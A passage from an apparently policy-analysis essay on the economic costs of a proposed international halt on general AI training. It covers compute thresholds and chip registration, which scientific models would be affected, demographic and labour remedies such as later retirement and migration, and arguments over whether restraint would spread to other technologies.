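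The draft treaty also restricts groups of chips. Any group with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that governments have declared and inspectors can visit. Countries have 120 days to register these groups and must then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners need approval to move AI chips, even within a country. Inspectors treat broken chips as working until officials have certified their destruction.

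The two rules reinforce each other. Running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of chips just under the limit could therefore train a small model easily, but could train a forbidden one only very slowly.

### Which scientific models would be allowed

The table applies the draft's limits to well-known scientific systems. The ESM3 figure comes from its developers. The Evo 2 figures are calculated from each model's size and the amount of training data. The other figures are calculated from the published number of chips and training time, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

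| System | Purpose | Training, in FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast (2024) | Weather | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein shapes | 3 × 10²¹ | Free |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | 9 × 10²¹ | Free, but near the limit |
| OpenVLA (2024), further training only | Robot control | 1 × 10²² | At the monitoring limit |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Proteins with drugs and DNA | about 5 × 10²² | Monitored |
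| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | Genomes | 1 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| ESM3 (2024) | Protein design | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | Genomes | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

These limits would hardly affect weather forecasting. They would affect biology more, because some of its newest models learn from billions of sequences the way chatbots learn from text. ESM3's training exceeded the limit by only 7%, so its developers could have complied by training it slightly less, though the limit would have ruled out a successor ten times larger.

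Under Aguirre's proposal, developers could train every system in the table without reporting it. They could also train models hundreds of times larger than ESM3. The claim that narrow AI would be almost unaffected is therefore convincing for his caps, but much less convincing for the treaty that would enforce a halt at today's level.

Scientific AI can still advance without more computing. DeepMind reported that training one AlphaGenome model, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, took four hours and half the computing used for its 2021 predecessor. Such progress comes from better methods, which the treaty would also restrict if they could make general AI more capable or allow it to be trained with much less computing. The biology model Evo 2, for example, uses a new design that handles very long sequences more efficiently than the standard one. Inspectors would have to decide whether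 a design like that could also help someone build superintelligence.

Hospitals and laboratories could also adapt older general models into many specialised versions throughout a halt, because the 10²³ limit on further training is about ten times what OpenVLA needed. However, the models' general knowledge would gradually go out of date.

### Universities, cloud services, games and chip-making

The draft lists "every supercomputer" among the groups of chips that governments must declare. Isambard-AI, a research machine in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 340 times the limit. A university department with three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would also exceed it. Owners of small groups might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as many researchers already do when they rent computing.

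Monitoring could slow research unrelated to general AI. The draft lets officials limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model does, but large climate simulations also need fast connections. Officials could instead restrict chips to high-precision arithmetic, which would suit many simulations but make it harder to train narrow AI. If inspectors could not tell what a machine was doing, its owners would have to switch it off until the inspectors could.

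Cloud customers could keep running existing models, and data centres could stay in private hands. But inspectors might rerun a customer's declared work to check it, so companies would worry about trade secrets and hospitals about patient records. Scher and colleagues want verification methods that reveal as little as possible, and they expect it to take two to five years to develop secure monitoring built into chips. Until then, they would rely on people and cameras on site.

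Players of computer games would notice little at first. According to the *Summary* of the treaty, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so reaching the computing limit would take roughly 50 to 160 PCs. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is easier to reach, because in 2025 Apple began selling desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes available to their graphics processors. Three with that much memory in one room might count as a declared facility unless officials wrote the definition more carefully.

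The effects on chip-making could be larger. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring AI chip production would have small side effects, since very few companies are involved and AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips. That is plausible for monitoring, but the draft would also let officials cap the yearly output of AI chips, and it restricts research into better AI chips and into making "AI-relevant" components. Phones and laptops depend on many of the same manufacturing advances.

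Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose more. Without approval, members could not sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, even one unrelated to AI. That technology dates from about 2011, so the rule would cover chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. This restriction would put strong pressure on countries to join, and the halt would harm the whole economy of any country that still refused.

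### A fixed limit and better technology

A limit that affects only large companies today could eventually affect households. If computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, as in the estimate PauseAI quotes, the $500,000 group of chips would cost about $31,000 after ten years and $2,000 after twenty. A typical PC would match one H100 after four to eight years and reach the limit of 16 H100s after 14 to 18 years. Aguirre admits that his caps would also cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually single chips.

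Governments could raise the limit on training as hardware improved, but then many more people could train a dangerous model. They could keep the limit fixed, but they would then have to inspect far more users. Or they could stop hardware from improving, as Scher and colleagues propose, which would spare ordinary users from inspection but deny them cheaper computing. Over a 50-year halt, stopping hardware improvements might do more harm than the limits on training.

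Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly because, at that rate, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous systems.

Even if the restrictions worked well and the requirement fell only a tenth as fast, it would still fall by a factor of 243 over 50 years. To give the same protection, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than was used to train GraphCast and only slightly more than was used for AlphaFold 2. The limit on groups of chips would drop to about 7% of the computing power of a single H100, less than that of a present-day gaming PC. A 20-year halt would be far easier, since the same slow progress would reduce the requirement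 only ninefold. Narrow AI would therefore do more to offset the costs of a short halt than those of a long one.

Governments might find such low limits impossible to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other controls do. They report that satellites reliably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones. In the data they cite, about 3.4 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips belong to smaller companies or unknown owners outside China. If these chips were similar to H100s, they would make up 210,000 groups of 16. Finding a few dozen chips could mean searching ordinary offices and university buildings.

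### Exemptions and licences

Defenders of a halt propose exemptions to protect useful narrow AI. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for medical technology, self-driving cars and other safe purposes. Smaller runs in these fields could be approved by default. Such an exemption would probably cover ESM3 and perhaps Evo 2, so the bans in the table would not be final.

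The United States and China could each veto an exemption. A European laboratory that wanted to build a larger protein model would need both governments to accept it, even during a trade dispute between them. Officials would also have reason to be cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice a medicine that nobody discovered. Fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would help.

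Aguirre would rely more on liability and licences. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers would face ordinary liability if they could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or if it was trained and run well below his computing caps. Licensing requirements would become stricter as systems became more capable, from simple notification for the least capable to guarantees of safety and control for the most capable. This would burden most scientific laboratories less than the treaty's inspections, but it would also allow general AI to advance much further.

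Some plans would concentrate large training runs in one international laboratory. During a halt, that laboratory could be limited to narrow projects, such as training large protein or climate models for scientists everywhere. Inspectors would watch one site instead of hundreds. But researchers would have to compete for time on its machines, and a country that seized it would gain a ready-made facility for building general AI.

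## Remedies that need no AI

A country short of workers can keep people in their jobs longer, employ more women, admit migrants or raise the birth rate. It can also try to make its workers and researchers more productive, or to change human biology. These remedies differ greatly in how much they would help during a halt and how soon.

### Working longer

Later retirement acts fastest, because the workers already exist and know their jobs. Germany shows how large the effect can be. Its old-age dependency ratio was 36.9 in 2020 and will be 47.4 in 2050, according to an official projection in Sozialpolitik-aktuell's *Demografische Quotienten*. The age groups that DZHW (2023), a German research centre, reproduces from the same projection imply about 22.5 million people aged 65 and over in 2050, of whom roughly 5 million will be under 70. A ratio of 47.4 then means about 47.4 million people aged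 20 to 64. If working age ended at 70, the 5 million would move from one group to the other:

(22.5 − 5) ÷ (47.4 + 5) = 33.4 per 100.

Working five years longer would therefore more than offset 30 years of population ageing. The effect is this strong because each person who delays retirement means one more worker and one fewer pensioner.

In practice, many people in their late sixties are ill or cannot find an employer who wants them. If only half of the 5 million worked, the ratio would be about 40. The OECD notes that the UN's forecast of Germany's ratio in 2050 is eight points higher than Eurostat's. With a starting ratio eight points higher, the result would be about 38 even if everyone worked to 70. German law already raises the pension age to 67 by 2031, which will provide part of the gain.

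Most rich countries would have to go further than Germany. Boulhol and Geppert (2018), in *Population ageing*, calculated how far the end of working age would have to rise between 2015 and 2050 to keep the dependency ratio constant. The OECD average was 8.4 years, with about 4.5 in Finland and Sweden and 15.5 in South Korea. They projected that life expectancy at 65 would rise by only 3.4 years over the same period, so the average person would lose five years of retirement.

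Governments have legislated much less. In OECD countries, the average normal pension age for men is 64.7 for those who retired in 2024 and will be 66.4 for those who started work that year, Il Sole 24 Ore reports from OECD figures. Denmark is the exception, with a pension age that will reach 70 by 2040 and could reach 74 by 2100, according to *Aging, Population Projections, and Public Pensions* (İmrohoroğlu, 2025). China has more room than most to raise its pension age, since women in manual jobs could until recently retire at 50. A reform that began in 2025 raises this to 55 over 15 years.

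People can work to 70 only if their health allows it. Gruss, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of about a million people over 50 in 41 countries for the IMF. They found that the average 70-year-old in 2022 had the cognitive ability of a 53-year-old in 2000. A gain of 17 years in 22 is hard to believe. Grip strength and lung function showed weaker trends, so the result is more encouraging for office workers than for builders and nurses. Poorer and less educated people also had worse health, and the gap had not narrowed.

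### More people in work

If nothing changes, ageing will lower growth in GDP per person in the OECD from 1.0% a year to 0.6% between 2024 and 2060, according to Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025). By 2060 people would be 14% poorer than if employment had kept growing as it did before the pandemic. Bassanini and colleagues assume output per worker keeps growing at its 2006–19 pace, so their forecast includes no boost from general AI.

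Bassanini and colleagues then estimate how much each reserve of labour could add to growth. If older people left work as slowly as they do in the best tenth of OECD countries, growth would be about 0.2 points a year higher. Closing the employment gap between men and women would also add 0.2 points, and closing the gap in hours another 0.16. In France, Italy and Spain, employing more older people would alone cancel the effect of ageing. In Japan and South Korea, two of the countries that have aged fastest, it would add less than 0.05 points, because more than a fifth of people over 65 there already have jobs.

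Part of the GDP gain from women's employment is an accounting effect. Women in the OECD do about four hours of unpaid housework and care a day, and men about two. If a woman takes a job and pays someone to look after her father, GDP counts both jobs as new output, though she used to care for him unpaid. The true gain is the difference between what she produces at work and what she produced at home.

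Gruss and colleagues studied a similar package for the world economy, with better health for older workers, later retirement and smaller gender gaps. It would raise global growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2050, offsetting almost three-quarters of the drag from demographic change. In a companion article, Gruss and Noureldin (2025) call the assumed improvements "within reach" because most countries have matched them over the past two decades. Averaged over the rest of the century, the package adds only 0.3 points a year and offsets a third of the drag. Employment can rise from 67% to 80% only once, so these measures suit a 20- or 30-year halt much better than one of 50 years or more.

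### Migration

The UN Population Division's *Replacement Migration* (2000) estimated how many migrants ageing countries would need by 2050. The estimates vary greatly depending on the goal.

| Goal, 2000–2050 | European Union | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the population constant | 47 million | 17 million | 1.5 million |
| Keep the working-age population constant | 79 million | 32 million | 6.4 million |
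| Keep the ratio of workers to old people constant | 674 million | 524 million | 5.1 billion |

South Korea would have needed to take in most of the world's population at the time. The UN called the figures in the last row "totally unrealistic". They are so high because migrants grow old too. Someone who arrives at 30 improves the ratio for 35 years and then makes it worse, so the country needs a larger group of migrants to support the earlier one. The same study found that most countries could keep their ratios constant by raising the upper limit of working age to about 75.

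A less extreme target would be for Germany to return to its 2020 ratio by 2050. That would take about 13.6 million more people of working age, or 540,000 a year for 25 years. The official projection already assumes net migration of 250,000 a year from 2033, so total net migration would have to be about three times that. Raising the retirement age to 70 would improve the ratio more, with no extra migration.

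Effects on income per person are smaller still, since migrants add to the population as well as to output. Bassanini and colleagues calculate that if the median OECD country raised net migration to 0.61% of its population a year, growth per person would be 0.13 percentage points higher than with no migration. This figure understates how much migration eases particular shortages, above all in elderly care, and leaves out total output, which helps a country carry its debts. Migration matters more over a longer period. İmrohoroğlu compares US Census Bureau projections in which America's dependency ratio in 2100 is about 25 points lower with high immigration than with none.

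Migration cannot make the world's population younger, and not every country can take in more people than it loses. Migration could make the world richer, because the same person usually produces far more in a rich country than in a poor one. The economist Michael Clemens wrote in 2011 that, by published estimates, removing all barriers to migration could raise world output by 50% to 150%. Gains of that size would require a large share of humanity to move.

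The supply of young migrants will also shrink. India's fertility rate is already below replacement, and according to Gruss and colleagues, the working-age share of the population will be falling in most low-income countries too by 2070. But Africa will have growing numbers of young adults throughout a halt of normal length. Until the 2070s, rich countries' willingness to admit migrants will probably limit migration more than the number of people who want to come.

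### Birth policy

Family policy can raise births somewhat, but no country with low fertility has used it to get back to replacement level and stay there. France has supported large families since before the Second World War. Laurent Toulemon and colleagues estimated in 2008, when French women were having about two children each, that this support had raised fertility by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 children per woman. By 2025 fertility had fallen below 1.6 and deaths outnumbered births, though the policies were largely still in place.

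The Nordic countries had a similar experience. In Norway, Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues compared districts that opened nurseries at different times. They found that increasing nursery places from none to enough for 60% of preschool children led the average woman to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children by age 35, among the largest effects measured for a family policy. Yet fertility has fallen steeply across the region since 2010, in Finland from almost 1.9 children per woman to about 1.25. Nurseries probably still keep births higher than they would otherwise be, but they did not prevent this fall.

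Hungary spends around 5% of GDP on families by its government's count, including lifelong tax exemptions for mothers and cheap loans that it forgives as parents have more children. Fertility rose from about 1.2 children per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, then fell to about 1.4 by 2024. The Czech rate followed almost the same curve, from 1.4 to 1.8 and back, without a comparable programme. Hungary's policy may have helped, but much of the rise would probably have happened anyway, as women had the children they had postponed.

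South Korea's births rose from 230,000 in 2023 to about 254,000 in 2025, and its fertility rate rose from 0.72 to about 0.8. Couples who had put off weddings during the pandemic married, and the government increased payments and parental leave. The relatively large generation born in the early 1990s also reached its thirties. That generation will soon be past the usual age for having children, and the generations after it are much smaller.

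A child born today will not start work for about 20 years. If policy raised fertility in the model country from the section on population from 1.5 to 1.7 children per woman, at once and permanently, the dependency ratio would be unchanged after 20 years. It would be 39 instead of 40 after 30 years, and 43 instead of 46 after 50 years. By year 20 the country would also have about four more children to support for every 100 people of working age. Bassanini and colleagues find that even a return to replacement fertility by 2035, which they consider almost certainly overoptimistic, would do little for GDP per person by 2060.

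Over a century the effect is large. In the UN projections that İmrohoroğlu uses, Japan's ratio is 78 in 2100 on the central path, up from 52 today. It is about 120 if women have half a child fewer on average, and only slightly above 52 if they have half a child more. Birth policy is therefore a way to prepare for a halt that might never end, but it is almost useless for getting through one that lasts 30 years.

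### Getting more from researchers and workers

Some scientists could achieve much more if they moved to another country. Ruchir Agarwal and colleagues found that medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries. They estimated in 2023 that removing the financial obstacles for such students could raise the scientific output of future generations by 42%. If total research effort rose by that much, technology could keep growing by 1% a year for about 12 years, under the equation in the section on research with β at 3. That is probably too optimistic, because Olympiad medallists are not typical researchers. The American government also made immigration harder in September 2025, when it put a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers abroad.

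Funding reform could free researchers' time. In surveys, American scientists with federal grants say they spend more than 40% of their research time on applications, reports and other administration. Cutting that share from 42% to 21% would give them 36% more time for research, though some of the paperwork prevents fraud or protects patients. Giving good scientists longer and freer grants may also help. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for years and tolerates early failure, with similar scientists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes scientists produced about twice as many papers in the most cited 1%. They also had larger budgets and more prestige, so freedom may not explain the whole difference.

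Australia set a good precedent for competition policy in the 1990s, when it opened electricity, telecommunications, transport and other protected industries to competition. The country's Productivity Commission estimated that the resulting changes raised GDP by about 2.5%. A government can make such reforms within ten years, but it can't repeat them in industries it has already opened.

Estimates for housing are less reliable. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti calculated in 2019 that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated building like the median American city, more people could have moved there for well-paid jobs and the country's output would have been 3.7% higher. Brian Greaney later found errors in the model and argued that the corrected effect is much smaller. Cheaper housing might still help with an ageing population, because high housing costs are one reason couples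 delay having children.

### Slower ageing

Medicine that slowed ageing would let people work longer in better health. Andrew Scott and colleagues estimated in 2021 that adding a year to life expectancy in this way would be worth $38 trillion to Americans. Most of that is the value people place on being alive and well, which governments cannot spend on pensions. In an earlier study, Dana Goldman and colleagues found that delayed ageing would increase public spending unless the eligibility age for benefits also rose.

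In the model country, a five-year increase in lifespan would eventually raise the dependency ratio from 46 to 63, but if people also worked five years longer, the ratio would fall to 43. People would accept later retirement more easily if they were healthy.

No convincing trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in humans. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent kidney transplant rejection, reliably lengthens the lives of mice. A proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin would take about six years, and its organisers have struggled for a decade to fund it. A cheap drug that worked could matter within a 30-year halt, but nobody can sensibly include one in a budget forecast.

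### Smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to use a halt to make some people more intelligent, in the hope that those people could solve the alignment problem. The best-studied method is embryo selection. Parents undergoing in vitro fertilisation have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score. The expected gain is

gain = *z* × *s*,

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among the embryos, and *z* says how far the best of them should lie above the average. For ten embryos, *z* is about 1.54.

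In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom assumed that genetic prediction would become good enough for the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos to have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 points, and choosing the best of 100 adds 19. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection using the genetic scores then available would add only about 2.5 points. Companies now advertise larger gains, but nobody has yet tested these claims on grown children born from selected embryos.

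Small average gains can have large effects at the top of the IQ range. With a gain of 10 points, children would be seven times as likely to have an IQ above 145. But if 3% of births, roughly the share of American babies conceived by IVF, involved such selection, the number of people above 145 would rise by only a fifth. With a gain of 2.5 points, it would rise by 2%.

These children would also need time to grow up. One born in 2028 might finish a doctorate around 2055, too late for a 20-year halt and nearly too late for a 30-year one. A 50-year halt would give the oldest of them about two decades of research. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a faster method, in which laboratories grow eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and select embryos over several generations without anyone being born. Five rounds might add as many as 65 IQ points, but nobody can do this with human cells yet. Genetic changes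 to adult brains would avoid the wait but are even more speculative. Someone who expects enhanced humans to make AI safe should therefore plan for a halt of at least 50 years, and probably also for laws that permit the research. Many European countries forbid parents to select embryos for anything except serious disease.

### What a determined country could achieve

The next table adds up rough gains in income per person by 2060. For labour, it uses two-thirds of the full potential, which Bassanini and colleagues consider a more reachable goal. Reaching that goal would raise annual growth from 0.6% to 0.9%.

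| Remedy | Income per person in 2060 | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| More older workers, women and migrants | +11% | From the first years |
| Competition reform on the Australian scale | +2.5% | Within 10 years |
| Housing reform, on the original estimate | +3.7% | 10 to 20 years |
| 42% more research effort | +7% | Gradually |
| Higher birth rate | about zero | After 2050 |
| Embryo selection | about zero | After 2055 |
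| All together | +26% | |

Making up for the 14% loss from ageing would take a 16% gain, so a gain of 26% is more than enough. If the number of researchers also stopped growing, technology in 2060 would be about 11% lower than with steady growth of 1% a year. Making up for both losses would take a gain of around 30%, which the whole package would nearly provide. A country that managed only the labour measures would recover about a third of the combined loss.

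Spread over 36 years, 26% is about 0.65 points of growth a year. That is similar to the middle of the World Bank's estimates for AI and far below its "transformative" scenario. The remedies can therefore replace the growth that cautious economists expect from AI, but not the growth that AI developers promise. Like the world's untapped researchers, the remedies would also be available without a halt, so they mainly determine whether a halt would mean slow growth or stagnation.

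South Korea is the only OECD member where the share of people in work would fall by 2060 even if it fully used all its reserves of labour.

### Why governments have done so little

Most of these measures have been known for decades. Raising the retirement age takes years of pension from people who are about to receive them, and in ageing countries they are a large group of voters. France raised its minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023 after months of strikes, and in December 2025 parliament suspended the increase until 2028. *Rente mit 70* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a new debate in Germany about retirement at 70, after reports that the government's pension commission was considering it. Germany had 16.7 million people aged 67 or over in 2024 and will have at least 20.5 million by the late 2030s, so the reform will be harder to pass the longer politicians wait. It is also unfair to people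 in hard manual jobs, who start work earlier and die younger. Exempting them would make the reform easier to defend but reduce its savings.

Large increases in migration often provoke a backlash, even when the economic gains would be clear. Bassanini and colleagues add that language courses, training and housing for newcomers are expensive and hard to expand quickly. Homeowners vote against new building near them, protected firms lobby against competitors, and childcare costs money long before the children pay taxes.

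The hope that AI will solve the problem gives politicians another reason to wait. A halt would remove that hope, which might make it easier to tell voters that they will have to work until 70. But a halt could also bring a recession in its first years, when it would be hardest to ask voters to work longer.

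## Whether restraint on AI would spread to other technologies

The cost estimates so far assume that a halt would restrain only AI and the computing behind it, which some opponents doubt. If governments and voters also became readier to forbid new reactors, crops or gene therapies, other sources of growth would weaken just when the world depended on them to make up for the lack of advanced AI. Suppose income per person would grow by 1% a year under a halt, and wider caution reduced that to 0.5%. After 40 years, people would be 18% poorer than if the halt had affected AI alone.

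### Thiel and Andreessen

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, made two arguments against stopping technology in *Part II*, an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview. The first, which resembles Benjamin Friedman's, is that a society with zero growth turns nasty and autocratic. The second is that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government they would not otherwise want. To stop anyone from programming dangerous AI, he said, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Thiel calls the person who could come to rule such a government the Antichrist, and expects him to promise "peace and safety". He agrees that some technologies are dangerous, but thinks not developing them is even more dangerous.

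*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Thiel has since applied this idea to AI safety researchers and climate activists. He thinks they are unwittingly helping to build what a world ruler would need, including treaties, harmonised regulations and coordinated AI moratoriums. In a 2025 lecture reported by SpaceDaily, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example. This describes Yudkowsky poorly, since he wants work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines to continue during a halt. But Thiel's argument does not depend on the description being accurate, because later governments could use institutions built for a narrow purpose to control much more.

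Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not refute it. A bigger problem is that Thiel's first argument concerns zero growth, whereas most proposed halts would let other technologies advance. *EA as Antichrist*, a forum post that reconstructs his reasoning, addresses this by adding the premise that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future. If that is true, a halt would cause stagnation even if restraint never spread to other technologies; otherwise, Thiel has to show that it would spread.

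The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen treats caution about different technologies as a single movement. His 2023 manifesto claims that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades", under names that include existential risk, sustainability and degrowth. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he considers any attempt to impede AI a form of murder because AI could prevent deaths. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called his case for medical AI powerful but said his list of enemies weakened it.

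Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" calls the precautionary principle an enemy. The principle holds that governments may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. German officials developed it in the early 1970s, largely for clean-air policy, though Andreessen writes that people invented it to prevent the spread of civilian nuclear power. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus complains that the manifesto cites no empirical studies and ignores that regulation has made flying safe.

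### What enforcement would have to reach

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that control would spread because a narrower ban would eventually fail, even if no one became more afraid of technology. He cites an estimate that training a human-level AI might one day take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's ban on training begins. Even if an international ban made chips ten times more expensive, further progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

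Algorithms may improve even faster. Barnett cites an uncertain estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine months. If chips also kept getting cheaper at their usual pace, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in about six years. Many algorithmic advances come from small experiments and published papers, so Barnett thinks governments could stop them only by monitoring researchers worldwide and suppressing what people ordinarily consider free speech.

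They would also have to stop countries from breaking the agreement. Barnett suggests that a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a world government, perhaps created by war against countries that refused to join.

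Thiel draws the opposite lesson from international tax policy. In the 2025 lecture he complained that tax treaties and financial surveillance had made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Both accounts are partly right. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in 2023 that household tax evasion through offshore accounts had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years, after more than 100 countries agreed to exchange bank information. Low-tax countries still attract corporate profits. Intrusive cooperation can achieve a lot without a world government, but an AI halt might fail if even a few countries or companies escaped it.

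A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that countries would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies. The commenter's prediction is more plausible for democracies. If it is right, a halt would be more likely to collapse than to become a global tyranny. Barnett admits that his conclusion is uncertain, and says he would consider a police state the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

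*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's argument that preventing all irreversible social change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific dangers, such as nuclear war. This distinction helps supporters of a limited halt, because a 50-year ban on one technology is closer to preventing a specific danger. However, AI research is harder to separate from ordinary computing than weapons are from ordinary industry.

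### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. Several involve more restraint than anyone intended. Badly designed regulation might slow useful applications while paperwork crowded out real safety work. A recession could make people see life as a zero-sum battle for resources. Enforcement could create a strong control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A brief moratorium could also become what he calls a "de facto permaban".

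Other items on the list would make restraint less likely. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no catastrophe followed, fewer people would listen to their next warning. A push for a pause might also unite AI companies and officials against safety researchers. Even a successful pause could shift work into secret programmes or military laboratories. A failed halt could make governments less willing to restrain other dangerous technologies.

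Bostrom also explains how a pause could become permanent without anyone planning it. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades will suit them. After that, their successors will have the same reason to wait. Competition would normally end such delays, but an international body that controlled all advanced AI would have no competitors. Bostrom therefore thinks a worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent than a pause by one leading company, which ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if it comes from officials' practical judgement.

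Hanson adds in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026) that regions that blocked big changes have fared badly on average. He says committees with the power to allow a change once it looks safe have typically blocked it indefinitely. Asked for an example, he named nuclear energy. When a reader pointed out that the five largest nuclear countries have more than 270 working reactors, Hanson answered that the potential was vastly larger. Another reader noted that people under a regional ban can see what they are missing by looking at other regions, which would not be possible under a worldwide halt.

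### What happened to other restricted technologies

Restraint on AI could spread to other technologies in several ways. Courts could treat a ban as a precedent, an agency could start regulating other fields, enforcement could require controls on related research, and voters could come to expect bans. Past restrictions provide some evidence on each.

**Nuclear power.** American regulators tightened rules on reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Barnett notes that US nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because agencies could keep adding requirements. Weak demand and high construction costs also contributed. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that the first German closures cost society about $12 billion a year, mostly through deaths from coal plant pollution.

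Opposition to nuclear reactors spread to other countries more than to other technologies. Italy abandoned nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. But hospitals kept using radioactive materials, and Germany became a leading builder of wind and solar power. In 2023 the American nuclear regulator decided to regulate future fusion plants more like particle accelerators than like existing reactors.

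Of the past cases, genetically modified (GM) crops most support the fear that restraint would spread. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. It resumed some approvals in 2004, but its farmers can still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that a 2001 law on GM organisms also covered crops made with newer gene-editing methods. The GM rules also applied to medicines, and in 2020 the EU suspended some of them to avoid delaying trials of Covid vaccines.

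Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the restrictions cost European farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's GDP. The losses may have been greater elsewhere, since some African governments avoided GM crops partly to protect exports to Europe. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay of Golden Rice, which was modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. However, the crop also had technical problems. In December 2025, seven years after the court's ruling, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

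In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California the next year, they agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within about two years. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. There is no reliable estimate of how much harm the moratorium did, but it lasted less than a year, so the harm was probably small.

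The NIH committee responsible for the rules did later extend its oversight to gene therapy trials. It reviewed them until 2019, although the Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing the same trials.

The rules that followed the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA loosened because researchers could do most of the experiments safely and report what they found. A halt on general AI would forbid many of the experiments that might show whether stronger systems were safe. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for cautious development, but a weak reason to expect governments to relax a halt soon.

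Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so children inherit the changes. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. These bans have not prevented gene editing in patients. In 2023, British and American regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease. Nobody can estimate well what benefits the bans have prevented, because no one has shown that germline editing is safe.

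In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues estimated that American output in the field then fell 35–40% short of its expected level, although much of the gap closed within a few years. Objections to destroying embryos were older than the debate about cloning, so the funding limits are weak evidence that restraint on cloning spread to other research. The ban on germline editing is also easier to confine than a ban on general AI would be, because officials can allow laboratory work and forbid pregnancies, while general AI has no equally clear boundary.

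### Strictness from one field to another

If caution spread easily, a government that was strict about one technology should become strict about most others. In 2005, James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing how Europe and the United States had regulated 100 risks, chosen at random from nearly 3,000. They found little overall difference between 1970 and 2004, with a slight shift towards greater strictness in Europe. Europe was stricter about GM food, and the United States about blood donors who might carry mad cow disease. The comparison would not detect a general rise in caution that affected both sides equally.

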